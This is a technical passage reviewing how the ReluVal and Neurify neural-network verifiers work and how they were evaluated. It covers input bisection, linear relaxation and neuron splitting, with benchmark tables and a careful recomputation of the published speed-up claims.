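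In the example, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 for x and 3 − 1 = 2 for y, and the ranges are 2 and 4 wide. The scores are therefore 2 for x and 8 for y, so ReluVal would bisect y, the better choice. (The paper's pseudocode for this step uses only the upper end of the gradient interval. That would rank an input with a strongly negative gradient last, however great its influence. The formula in the text uses the absolute value, and so do Liu and colleagues.)

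#### The monotonicity shortcut

ReluVal also tests whether the gradient interval for an input contains no negative values or no positive ones. If so, the output can only rise, or only fall, as that input increases, so its extreme values are at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then checks only those two end values and never bisects that input again.

In the example, the output rises with both inputs, so its minimum is at x = 4 and y = 1 and its maximum is at x = 6 and y = 5. Running the network at these two points gives the exact output range, [6, 16].

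This reasoning is valid for a limit on a single output. A comparison between two scores requires the *difference* between them to be monotone. Two scores that both rise with an input can still be furthest apart, or change order, in the middle of its range, and checking only the two ends would miss that.

#### Sharing the work between processor cores

The two halves of a bisected box are independent problems, so different cores can work on them at the same time, which simplex pivots don't allow. Dividing the work evenly is difficult because some parts of the input space need far more splitting than others, and ReluVal can't predict which. Wang and colleagues found that most threads soon sat idle while a few kept splitting. Starting a new thread for every box would have wasted time on scheduling. While running, ReluVal therefore identifies the parts of the search likely to go deepest and redistributes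 them among the idle threads.

### Does splitting always work?

Wang and colleagues prove that plain interval arithmetic converges to the true output range as the pieces shrink. Symbolic intervals are at least as tight, so they converge too. The proof relies on the interval computation being *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that there is a fixed number L such that the output interval for any box X is at most L·w(X) wide, where w(X) is the length of the box's longest side. Every ReLU network satisfies this, because each layer can widen an interval only by a fixed factor and a ReLU never widens it.

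Now cut each side of the box into N equal parts, compute the output interval on every piece and take the union. Compared with the true output range, the width of this union has an error of at most

$$\frac{2L \cdot w(X)}{N}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the union can extend past the true output range at both ends. The union's upper end is also the upper end of some piece's interval. That interval contains at least one true output and is at most L·w(X)/N wide, so its upper end exceeds the true maximum by at most L·w(X)/N. The same argument bounds the error at the lower end.

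In the first example, plain intervals gave [0, 22] for a true range of [6, 16], an error of 12. Halving both inputs produces four pieces whose intervals together cover [3, 19], which reduces the error to 6. L is 7 in this network, so the bound for N = 2 guarantees only an error of at most 28. The bound guarantees that enough splitting will reduce the error, but it is a poor guide to how much splitting a given network needs.

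The result goes back to a theorem in a textbook that Moore co-wrote. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) proved a version for functions of one variable in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

A shrinking error is enough to prove a property that holds with some margin, because the error eventually becomes smaller than the margin. If the network's output can reach the limit exactly, the search may never end. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with the network x + max(0, y − x), which computes the larger of x and y. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output is at most 1. The property is true, so no midpoint violates it. However often the verifier bisects, one of the boxes has its corner at x = y = 1. Within that box y − x can be positive or negative,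 so the upper bound remains slightly above 1. ReluVal's method is therefore not strictly complete, although few practical properties are likely to hold with no margin.

#### Five inputs or 784

Cutting each side of a box with d inputs into N parts produces Nᵈ pieces. (The formula in the ReluVal paper takes the union over only the N pieces along the diagonal, which doesn't cover the rest of the box.) Halving the guaranteed error means halving every side, which multiplies the number of pieces by 2ᵈ. That is a factor of 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small image.

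ReluVal does better than this in practice because it splits only the boxes that are still undecided, and only along the inputs that matter most. But the growth is still exponential. For this reason, later papers, including *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), treat input splitting as unsuitable for images and favour splitting on ReLU states.

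*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* points out that one advantage of input splitting is that it works with any activation function. Fixing a ReLU's state removes the approximation altogether because each half of the function is linear, but a smooth curve such as tanh has no linear parts to separate. The convergence proof also covers tanh and similar functions, but ReluVal's symbolic propagation supported only the ReLU and a few piecewise-linear variants.

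### What each technique contributed

Wang and colleagues measured how much each of the three main techniques shrank the search. The depth of a box is the number of bisections that led to it.

| Technique | Cut in greatest depth | Cut in average depth | Cut in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Influence analysis | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

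A cut of 99.99% means the search ran about 10,000 times faster. This is consistent with halving the depth, since each additional level can double the number of boxes. For example, a search 13 levels deep instead of 26 has about 8,000 times fewer boxes at the bottom. For the same reason, influence analysis made the search about 25 times faster by reducing the depth by only a tenth.

The figures are rough guides. Wang and colleagues describe several of them as "up to" values and don't say which networks and properties they used. The baselines also seem to differ. In their table, they compare everything with naive interval analysis, but in the text they compare influence analysis with splitting the inputs in a fixed order. Still, the ranking is clear, with symbolic intervals by far the most important technique. Wang and colleagues also report that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the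 output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain intervals.

Hjort and Rezine reran ReluVal on ACAS Xu and compared it with their own tool, DCut, which can cut the box at an angle to its sides. DCut picks an unstable neuron and cuts the box where the neuron's formula equals zero, so that the neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other. In the x + max(0, y − x) example, it cuts along the line y = x and proves the property with a single split.

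DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal on 93.53% of the ACAS Xu instances. On one instance of φ1, DCut needed 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal needed 621,592. On one instance of φ3, the counts were 64 and 33,000. ReluVal's finished boxes were concentrated at certain depths, with few in between, and Hjort and Rezine think this suggests that many of its bisections achieved nothing. Some of the difference may come from the tighter bounds DCut takes from Neurify, ReluVal's successor, rather than only from its cuts.

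Even so, DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the instances. It uses linear programming to place its cuts, which usually took more time than it saved. ReluVal's bisections are often wasteful, but each one takes so little time that the waste rarely matters on networks of this size.

### Violations, attacks and images

The five properties that Wang and colleagues added apply to seven instances in total:

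- φ11, on N(1,1): "strong right" scores lower than COC if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. This follows from φ5, which requires "strong right" to have the lowest score of all on the same box.
- φ12, on N(3,3): COC has the lowest score on the box of φ1 and φ2, where a slow intruder is far away.
- φ13, on N(1,1): COC has the lowest score if the intruder is at least 60,000 feet away and both aircraft are slow, whatever their directions.
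- φ14, on N(4,1) and N(5,1): the advisory is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, even if the previous advisory was "strong left".
- φ15, on the same two networks: the advisory is "strong left" if the intruder is near and approaching from the right.

Users can also let ReluVal continue after it finds a counterexample, to separate the safe parts of the box from the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this on three further properties, each of which requires the network to advise "strong right". In one property, tested on N(4,1), the distance varies from 400 to 10,000 feet and the other four inputs are fixed. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 pieces, each roughly a centimetre long. It proved 163,915 of them safe, found a violation in 98,229 and left one undecided. The network gives the required advice at every distance up to 6,402 feet, and the violations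 are all at greater distances.

A designer could use such a map to see where not to rely on the network. But "unsafe" means only that a piece contains at least one violation, and each of the three tests varied a single input. The other two tests each split a range of angles into 32,768 pieces. Splitting all five inputs that finely would produce about 4 × 10²² pieces.

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a method for finding inputs that a network gets wrong. The attack starts from a given input, the seed, and follows gradients towards a violation, but it can't prove that none exists. In a test on 40 ACAS Xu cases that do contain violations, ReluVal found one in all of them. The attack found one in 6 cases with 10 random seeds, 10 cases with 20 seeds, 17 with 30, 21 with 40 and 24 with 50.

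Even with 50 seeds, the attack missed 40% of the cases, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The result is less informative about which method is better at finding violations, because the attack was still improving as the number of seeds rose and Wang and colleagues didn't compare running times. A systematic search should also find every violation given enough time, except perhaps where the violating region is vanishingly thin.

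Finally, Wang and colleagues tried ReluVal on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The network has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, and it classifies 98.28% of the test images correctly. For each image, ReluVal checked whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel value may change by up to a given amount.

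ReluVal proved this for 956 of 1,000 randomly chosen images when changes of up to 1 were allowed, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and for 721 when changes of up to 2 were allowed. Wang and colleagues write that the share then drops quickly to zero as the permitted change grows, and that timeouts become more common. But their introduction reports a success rate of 39.4% on 5,000 images for changes of up to 5, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

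The successes probably came from permitted changes so small that most neurons stayed stable and the symbolic bounds were tight enough before any splitting. With so many inputs, extensive splitting is a very unlikely explanation. As the changes grow, more neurons become unstable and ReluVal replaces more formulas with constants, which loosens the bounds. Bisecting one pixel out of 784 does little to tighten them again.

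## Late 2018: Neurify and linear relaxation

ReluVal loses most of its precision at unstable neurons, where it replaces formulas with numbers and so discards the dependence on the inputs. Bisecting the input box makes up for this, but takes far too long on a network with hundreds of inputs.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei et al., 2018) introduced Neurify, a successor to ReluVal from the same team that changed both steps. Neurify keeps a formula at every unstable neuron, and it splits neurons instead of inputs. The paper reported that Neurify ran on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu, but the main aim was to verify larger networks.

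### Two lines instead of two numbers

Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron is a linear formula in the network's inputs, with a smallest value l < 0 and a largest value u > 0 over the box. Neurify encloses the neuron's output h = max(0, z) between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line runs through the origin with the same slope. Since z is a formula in the inputs, both bounds are too, and later layers can go on combining them. Wang and colleagues call this *symbolic linear relaxation*. Neither line is ever further from the true output than

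$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

The upper line is off by this amount at z = 0, and the lower line is off by the same amount at both ends of the input interval. ReluVal's constant upper bound can be off by u, which is always larger.

An example network computes max(0, x − y) − x, with x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. The property to verify is that the output is always negative. The neuron's input x − y ranges from −1 to 5, so the linear relaxation has slope 5/6.

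| Method | Lower bound on the neuron | Upper bound on the neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretization | 0 | 5 | [−6, 1] |
| Linear relaxation | 5/6 · (x − y) | 5/6 · (x − y + 1) | about [−5.17, −0.67] |
| True range | | | [−5, −1] |

Concretization fails because it combines a neuron value of 5, which requires x = 6, with x = 4. Under linear relaxation, the output's upper bound is 5/6 − x/6 − 5y/6. Its maximum is −0.67, at x = 4 and y = 1, so one pass proves the property. ReluVal would also soon prove the property in such a small case. If it bisects y at 3, the neuron is always active in one half and is at most 3 in the other, and the output is at most −1 in both.

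The gain is larger on the two-neuron network for which ReluVal needed seven boxes. Linear relaxation gives that network's true minimum of −4 without any splitting.

Liu and colleagues point out that the relaxed interval does not always lie inside the concretized one. In the example, the lower line falls to −0.83, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the network returned this neuron's value directly, ReluVal's [0, 5] would be the better bound.

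Wang and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines has a smaller maximum error. An anonymous reviewer gave a shorter argument in the NeurIPS reviews of *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). The ReLU's graph is convex, so the best upper line is the one through its two ends. Sliding any upper line down by its maximum error gives a lower line whose maximum error is no larger, and the reverse also works, so the best lower line has the same slope. The same reviewer doubted that the lower line should be chosen to minimize the maximum error. If a neuron is positive in most of the search, a steeper lower line would be more accurate for those positive values. Later tools, including CROWN and DeepPoly, choose the lower line differently.

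Deeper in the network, a neuron's input has separate lower and upper formulas. Neurify relaxes each one over its own range, which is tighter than using one common range for both. It scales the lower formula by that formula's own slope, or replaces it with 0 if it is never positive. It applies the sloping line to the upper formula, or leaves the formula unchanged if it is never negative. The paper's appendix mixes up the conditions for these cases and gives two different rules the same condition. A program that followed the appendix literally could leave unchanged an upper formula that goes negative, which is unsound.

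### The triangle and Fast-Lin

Ehlers had used the same upper line in Planet. Planet's linear program combines it with two lower limits, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, to enclose the ReLU in a triangle. Neurify's parallel lines enclose twice that area. A solver can apply both lower limits at once because h is a separate variable in the linear program, but a symbolic bound has to be a single formula. In the example above, the triangle gives an output range of [−5, −0.67], so the second lower limit improves only the lower end.

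The triangle's drawback is the time it takes to solve linear programs. According to Wang and colleagues, Ehlers estimated l and u by plain interval propagation, which led to large errors, but that was only his first step. Planet then solves two linear programs for each neuron, one for its minimum and one for its maximum, and can repeat the process with the improved ranges. On a network with 10,000 neurons, one round takes about 20,000 linear programs. Neurify gets its ranges from matrix multiplications instead.

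*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, April 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which uses the same pair of parallel lines as Neurify. Fast-Lin starts from the output and substitutes each layer's lines into the next until only the inputs remain. Because the two lines have the same slope, the output's upper and lower formulas differ only in their constants. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter had already derived the same procedure from the dual of a linear program.

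Fast-Lin looks for the largest change to an image that provably cannot alter the network's answer. On networks with 20 neurons per layer, it certified changes a third to a half as large as the exact limit, and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, which computed that limit. On larger networks, Fast-Lin and a companion method usually came within about 10% of bounds from linear programming, and ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. They handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. Weng and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the exact limit on every network, where n is the number of neurons and the size of the change is summed over all pixels.

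Fast-Lin cannot continue when its bound is inconclusive, and tighter linear bounds on each neuron would give only limited help. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that relaxing each neuron separately can give. These bounds closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) later got past this limit with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. Neurify gets past it by splitting the verification problem into smaller ones.

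### Splitting neurons

Wang and colleagues call their splitting procedure *directed constraint refinement*, and an example from their conference poster illustrates it. The inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, the two hidden neurons receive 2x − 3y and x + 4y, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 5.5.

The second neuron is always active. The first ranges from −3 to 2, so it is unstable, and its upper line is 0.4 · (2x − 3y + 3). The output's upper bound is then 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, which reaches 5.8 at x = y = 1. Neurify uses a linear programming solver to look for a point in the box where this formula exceeds 5.5. If the solver returns x = y = 1, Neurify runs the network there and gets 5, so the relaxation caused a false alarm.

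Neurify now splits the unstable neuron into its two cases:

- **Active, 2x − 3y > 0:** the output is exactly 3x + y, which is at most 3.67 under this constraint.
- **Inactive, 2x − 3y ≤ 0:** the output is exactly x + 4y, which is at most 5.

The solver finds no point above 5.5 in either case, so the property holds. In a larger network, other neurons would still be unstable after the split. Neurify would then check each new candidate by running the network on it, and split another neuron if the candidate was false. Sometimes no input satisfies all the constraints of a branch, so the solver finds no point and Neurify closes that branch too.

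The solver also compares scores better than ReluVal's separate intervals do. To verify that one class always scores higher than another, Neurify subtracts the second score's upper formula from the first score's lower formula and checks whether the difference can be negative.

Once Neurify has split every unstable neuron, no relaxation remains, so its analysis of each branch is exact. The method is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, unlike ReluVal. For example, one neuron split is enough to analyze the network x + max(0, y − x) exactly, which ReluVal cannot do with any number of input bisections. In the worst case, Neurify still needs 2ⁿ branches for n unstable neurons.

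#### Choosing the neuron

The order of the splits matters a lot. In a small example network from *Learning to Split* (2025), splitting one neuron closes a whole branch at once, while splitting another shows only which of two inputs is larger. Neurify splits unstable neurons in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each neuron's input, largest first. This adapts ReluVal's influence analysis from inputs to neurons.

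The paper does not fully specify the procedure. It writes the split neuron's input as a single formula, although a neuron that depends on earlier unstable neurons has two, a lower and an upper one. For such a neuron, a sound verifier can require only that the lower formula is at most 0 in the inactive case and that the upper formula is positive in the active case. These constraints are weaker than the true ones until the search has also split the earlier neurons. The NeurIPS reviewer also found it unclear how Neurify recomputes the ranges l and u after a split, and suggested that the solver's results could tighten them.

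#### Why the number of inputs matters

The effect of bisecting an input depends on how many inputs the network has. The width of a formula's range over a box is the sum of the inputs' contributions, and bisecting one input halves only its own contribution. If all inputs contribute equally, one bisection narrows the range by 10% with five inputs, by 0.06% with 784, and by less than 0.002% with 30,000. Splitting a neuron removes its entire relaxation error, however many inputs the network has.

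With few inputs, bisection has advantages besides tighter bounds in every layer. Each subproblem is still a plain box, which needs no solver. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* adds that bisection can't create contradictory subproblems, whereas fixing a neuron's state can.

Neuron splitting depends on how many neurons are unstable, but that number alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tested recent verifiers and found that timeouts can depend on the combination of the share of unstable neurons and the effective dimension of the network's gradient.

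### Evidence from handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the two techniques on four networks that classify MNIST digits. Three are fully connected, and the fourth is convolutional, with 4,804 ReLUs. As in ReluVal's MNIST test, they checked whether the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a given amount.

For the fully connected networks, they compared the average width of the output ranges over 100 images:

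| ReLUs | Plain intervals | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 111.87 | 52.22 |
| 100 | 230.27 | 101.72 |
| 1,024 | 1,271.19 | 624.27 |

Linear relaxation roughly halves the width of the bounds compared with plain interval arithmetic. ReluVal had already improved on plain interval arithmetic, so this result doesn't show how much Neurify's bounds gain over ReluVal's. Wang and colleagues also state that linear relaxation removes 59.64% more error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals, but no table in their paper supports that figure, which Liu and colleagues repeat.

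Wang and colleagues built a hybrid that tests the relaxation better. It uses the new bounds in ReluVal but keeps ReluVal's input splitting. With ten minutes per image, the hybrid solved 15% more cases on average than the original ReluVal. Neurify, which replaces the hybrid's input splitting with neuron splitting, solved up to 65% more. The first figure is an average and the second a maximum, so we can't tell from them which modification mattered more. The hybrid usually timed out when the permitted change to the image was large, as expected with 784 inputs.

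The convolutional network shows what splitting adds. The table combines two of the paper's results for 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image:

| Permitted change | Undecided, relaxation only | Undecided, with splitting | Holds | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
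| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Splitting decides 46 more images at a change of 5 and 55 more at a change of 25. At a change of 5, nearly all the decided cases are proofs. At 10 and above, 84 of the 85 cases that Neurify decided are violations, so there it works almost entirely as a search for counterexamples. This also explains why the number of undecided cases falls again at the bottom of the table. Larger changes make the property harder to prove but counterexamples easier to find. (The paper's summary table swaps the two verdicts for this network, listing 91 proofs and 476 violations instead of 476 and 91.)

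The largest fully connected network is close in size and accuracy to the one in the ReluVal paper, so the results can be roughly compared. ReluVal proved the property for 96% of images at a change of 1 and for 72% at a change of 2. Neurify proved it for 96% and 87%, and for 79% at a change of 5. The images and perhaps the time limits differed, but the gain at larger changes is too big to be due to chance.

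Neurify can also miss violations. On the same network it found eight at a change of 5 but only six at a change of 10, although any violation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. If both tests used the same images, Neurify missed at least two. Wang and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 60 cases where Neurify had found violations. The attack succeeded on 43% of them with five random starting points and on 47% with twenty. This test could only favour Neurify, because it excluded cases where the attack might find a violation that Neurify missed.

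Other researchers reused these problems. *DNNV* (2021), a framework for running many verifiers on the same tasks, includes 500 properties of the four MNIST networks as a benchmark.

Neurify did worse in an independent test. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) compared it with BaBSR, a neuron-splitting method from Bunel's group that solves a linear program for each subproblem. The test used 200 properties of a small convolutional MNIST network, each of which BaBSR had solved within a minute. Neurify, running on one processor core with a two-minute limit, timed out on 183 of them. The choice of properties favoured BaBSR, and Neurify was designed to run on many cores. But if the two methods were about equally good, Neurify should have solved far more than 17. The performance of a neuron-splitting method evidently depends on the quality of its bounds and on which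 neurons it splits.

### Malware and a driving network

Neurify also handled networks with far more inputs. Wang and colleagues trained three networks to recognize malware using Drebin, a collection of Android apps each described by hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no features. The networks took 545,334 of these features as input. The property to be checked was that a malicious app cannot pass as harmless merely by requesting extra permissions. Neurify decided 479 of 500 cases on the smallest network, which had 100 ReLUs, and 324 of 500 on the largest, which had 400.

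The paper's summary table lists 458 proofs and 21 violations for the smallest network, but its detailed table has these the other way round. The summary is almost certainly right here. Giving an attacker more options can't make a network safer, yet the detailed table shows fewer violations as the number at the head of each column, presumably the number of permitted additions, rises from 10 to 200.

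The largest network in the paper has 10,276 ReLUs and steers a car. Its design resembles NVIDIA's DAVE-2. It takes a 100 by 100 pixel colour image (30,000 inputs) and returns a steering angle. The property to verify is that the angle changes by less than 30 degrees when the image changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten images, with a limit of one hour each.

When every pixel could change independently by up to 1, Neurify proved the property for five images and timed out on the other five. For changes of up to 2, it proved one and found two violations, and for changes of up to 8, it found violations for all ten. Changes in brightness, which shift all pixels together, were much easier. Neurify proved all ten images safe for shifts of up to 10, and one of them for shifts of up to 100. For brightness changes, it bisected all the inputs simultaneously, which works well because such a change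 has only one degree of freedom.

Wang and colleagues describe Neurify as the first formal tool to check a variety of properties on a driving network of this size. Fast-Lin had already computed bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, but it could not refine them or produce counterexamples. The driving network is also easier to verify than its size suggests. Its filter sizes imply that 9,600 of its ReLUs are in the first layer, where the formulas are still exact, so relaxation errors can grow only in the few small layers that follow.

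The NeurIPS reviewer saw little hope of scaling the method to networks of the size used for ImageNet. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested Neurify on a much smaller DAVE-2 network, with 82,669 neurons, eight times as many as in the 2018 test. Neurify took about 20,000 seconds per property on average and returned "unknown".

To address this, they removed layers and trained the smaller network to imitate the original. A version with 74,045 neurons had a mean squared error of 0.008 relative to the original, and Neurify needed about 5,000 seconds per property to verify it. A version with 161 neurons took 30 seconds, but its error was 0.062. Proofs about either version do not apply to the original network, because the training makes the smaller network behave similarly but does not guarantee that it agrees with the original on every input.

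## How the 2018 speed-ups were measured

Wang and colleagues reported that, on average, ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex, Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal, and Neurify was 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. The ReluVal and Neurify papers also list the running times, so anyone can check all three figures.

### The running times

The times below are in seconds, and each is a total over all the networks in its row. The last three columns are recomputed from these times. A "≥" means Reluplex reached a time limit on at least one network.

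| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | Reluplex ÷ ReluVal | Reluplex ÷ Neurify | ReluVal ÷ Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | ≥443,560.73 | 14,603.27 | 458.75 | ≥30 | ≥967 | 32 |
| φ2 | 34 | 123,420.40 | 117,243.26 | 16,491.83 | 1.05 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| φ3 | 42 | 35,040.28 | 19,018.90 | 600.64 | 1.8 | 58 | 32 |
| φ4 | 42 | 13,919.51 | 441.97 | 54.56 | 31 | 255 | 8.1 |
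| φ5 | 1 | 23,212.52 | 216.88 | 21.38 | 107 | 1,086 | 10 |
| φ6 | 1 | 220,330.82 | 46.59 | 1.48 | 4,729 | 148,872 | 31 |
| φ7 | 1 | ≥86,400 | 9,240.29 | 563.55 | ≥9.4 | ≥153 | 16 |
| φ8 | 1 | 43,200.01 | 40.41 | 33.17 | 1,069 | 1,302 | 1.2 |
| φ9 | 1 | 116,441.97 | 15,639.52 | 921.06 | 7.4 | 126 | 17 |
| φ10 | 1 | 23,683.07 | 10.94 | 1.16 | 2,165 | 20,416 | 9.4 |
| φ11 | 1 | 4,394.91 | 27.89 | 0.62 | 158 | 7,089 | 45 |
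| φ12 | 1 | 2,556.28 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 24,580 | 19,664 | 0.8 |
| φ13 | 1 | ≥172,800 | 148.21 | 38.11 | ≥1,166 | ≥4,534 | 3.9 |
| φ14 | 2 | ≥172,810.86 | 288.98 | 22.87 | ≥598 | ≥7,556 | 13 |
| φ15 | 2 | 31,328.26 | 876.80 | 91.71 | 36 | 342 | 9.6 |
| **Total** | **176** | **≥1,513,100** | **177,844** | **19,301** | **≥8.5** | **≥78** | **9.2** |

Reluplex took at least 17.5 days for the whole set, ReluVal a little over two days, and Neurify less than five and a half hours. By total time, ReluVal was at least 8.5 times as fast as Reluplex, and Neurify at least 78 times as fast. Both figures are far below the published average speed-ups.

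The main reason is φ2, which takes up two thirds of ReluVal's total time and 85% of Neurify's, but only 8% of Reluplex's. Without φ2, the two ratios rise to at least 23 and 495. On φ2, ReluVal beat Reluplex by only 5%. Most of the networks violate this property, so ReluVal may have lost time there because it looks for counterexamples only at the midpoints of its boxes.

### Which average gives 200?

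Neither paper explains how Wang and colleagues averaged the ratios. These are the likely candidates:

| | ReluVal over Reluplex | Neurify over ReluVal | Neurify over Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 200 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Ratio of the total times | 8.5 | 9.2 | 78 |
| Median of the 15 ratios | 107 | 10 | 1,086 |
| Geometric mean | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2,300 | 16 | 14,200 |
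| Arithmetic mean, counting each ratio once per network | 216 | 20 | 1,570 |

The ratio of the totals is the right measure of how much faster all fifteen properties can be checked, and it depends almost entirely on the slowest ones. The median ratio is more useful to someone checking a single property, since half of the ratios are at or above it. It is still a poor forecast for any particular property because the individual ratios vary so widely, from 1.05 to 24,580 for ReluVal.

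The geometric mean is the fifteenth root of the product of the fifteen ratios. It suits ratios because a tenfold gain on one property and a tenfold loss on another cancel out. It also gives consistent results whichever tool is the baseline.

The arithmetic mean of the fifteen time ratios depends on which verifier's time is the numerator. Dividing Reluplex's time by ReluVal's on each property gives an average speed-up of 2,300, but 71% of that comes from φ12 alone, which took ReluVal a tenth of a second. If ReluVal's time is the numerator, ReluVal needed 12% of Reluplex's time on average, which suggests a speed-up of about 8.

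Wang and colleagues may have counted each property's ratio once for every network it covers, since this gives averages of 216 and 20, close to two of the published figures. Nearly two thirds of the 216 comes from φ12, which covers one network out of 176. If ReluVal had taken a tenth of a second longer on φ12, perhaps because the program was slow to start, that average would have dropped to 148.

None of these averages gives 5,000 for Neurify over Reluplex. The closest is the arithmetic mean without φ6, about 4,500. Wang and colleagues also describe the figure inconsistently. They write in the introduction that Neurify is 5,000 times faster "on average", but in the section on ACAS Xu that it is "up to" 5,000 times faster. Five of the fifteen ratios exceed 5,000, and the largest is 148,872, so 5,000 is not the maximum either. Wang and colleagues make a similar slip in the ReluVal paper, writing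 that "on average" the tool achieves "up to" a 200-fold speed-up.

### What the timeouts do to the ratios

When Reluplex reaches its time limit, its full running time is unknown, so the speed-up ratio is only a lower bound, and its size depends on the limit. Wang and colleagues note that they used different limits for different properties but don't list them. Judging by the times, the limits were probably 24 hours for φ7 and 48 hours for φ13. If Reluplex had also run for 48 hours on φ7 without finishing, the ratio for ReluVal would have been 19 instead of 9.4.

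φ8 probably belongs among the timeouts too, although neither paper marks it as one. Reluplex's time of 43,200.01 seconds is 12 hours almost to the hundredth of a second. In 2017 the same query had taken 40,102 seconds and ended with a counterexample. On six other properties that Reluplex finished in both tests (φ3 to φ6, φ9 and φ10), it took 12 to 24% longer in the 2018 test than in 2017. At that pace it would have needed at least 44,900 seconds for φ8, so a 12-hour limit would have cut it off.

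Timeouts also affect a comparison in the ReluVal abstract. Wang and colleagues write that ReluVal verified a property within four hours, while Reluplex was inconclusive on the same property after more than five days. The figures match φ1, where Reluplex's total is 5.1 days and ReluVal's is just over four hours. But these totals cover 45 networks, so Reluplex didn't spend five days on a single proof. It had finished 41 of the 45 networks in the 2017 test.

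Another way to compare tools is to count how many problems each one solves within a fixed time. A timeout counts as an unsolved problem, however long the limit was. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for handwritten digits, with 50 images per setting and 20 minutes per image, but not for ACAS Xu. They do report that Neurify decided all 178 of its ACAS Xu instances with a one-hour limit, finding that 141 hold and 37 are violated.

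The times in the φ2 row may not all cover the same networks. Wang and colleagues left N(4,2) and N(5,3) out of that row because rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples there, which reduces the total from 178 instances to 176. If Neurify's φ2 time covers all 36 networks, the comparison is slightly unfair to Neurify, although two networks out of 36 are unlikely to change the result much.

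### Machines and cores

The Reluplex and ReluVal times are identical to the last digit in both papers. Separate runs of a program almost never agree that closely, so Wang and colleagues almost certainly reused the old times and timed only Neurify. Any change of machine, compiler or libraries between the two sets of runs would therefore affect Neurify's measured speed-up over ReluVal.

It isn't clear how many cores ReluVal ran on. The ReluVal paper mentions an 8-core machine in its abstract but a 16-core server in its description of the set-up. The Neurify paper lists a server with 8 cores and the same amount of memory and version of Linux. The two servers may be the same machine, since an operating system can count 8 physical cores as 16.

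Neither paper states how many cores Reluplex used. It probably used one, since Wang and colleagues describe solvers like it as hard to parallelize. ReluVal and Neurify used many threads.

If ReluVal kept eight cores busy throughout, its total of 177,844 seconds corresponds to 1.42 million seconds of processor time, while Reluplex used at least 1.51 million. With sixteen busy cores, ReluVal would have used more processor time than the Reluplex total in the table, though timeouts cut that total short. Neurify would still have used nearly 10 times less processor time than Reluplex with eight busy cores, and 5 times less with sixteen. On the median property, ReluVal would still have used 13 times less than Reluplex with eight busy cores.

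The uncorrected ratio is the relevant one for an engineer waiting for a single difficult proof, who benefits from every extra core. For the benchmark as a whole, the corrected ratio is fairer, because the 176 instances are independent and someone with eight cores could run eight copies of Reluplex at once.

### Tests by other researchers

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, compared ReluVal and Reluplex with Marabou, Reluplex's successor, and with their own tool, NNV. NNV computes the set of all outputs that a network can produce for a given set of inputs, either exactly or approximately. They ran every tool with four cores on a desktop computer and checked φ3 and φ4 on all 45 networks. These are the total times in seconds:

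| Tool | φ3 | φ4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| NNV, exact | 1,371 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 |
| NNV, approximate | 52 | 19 |

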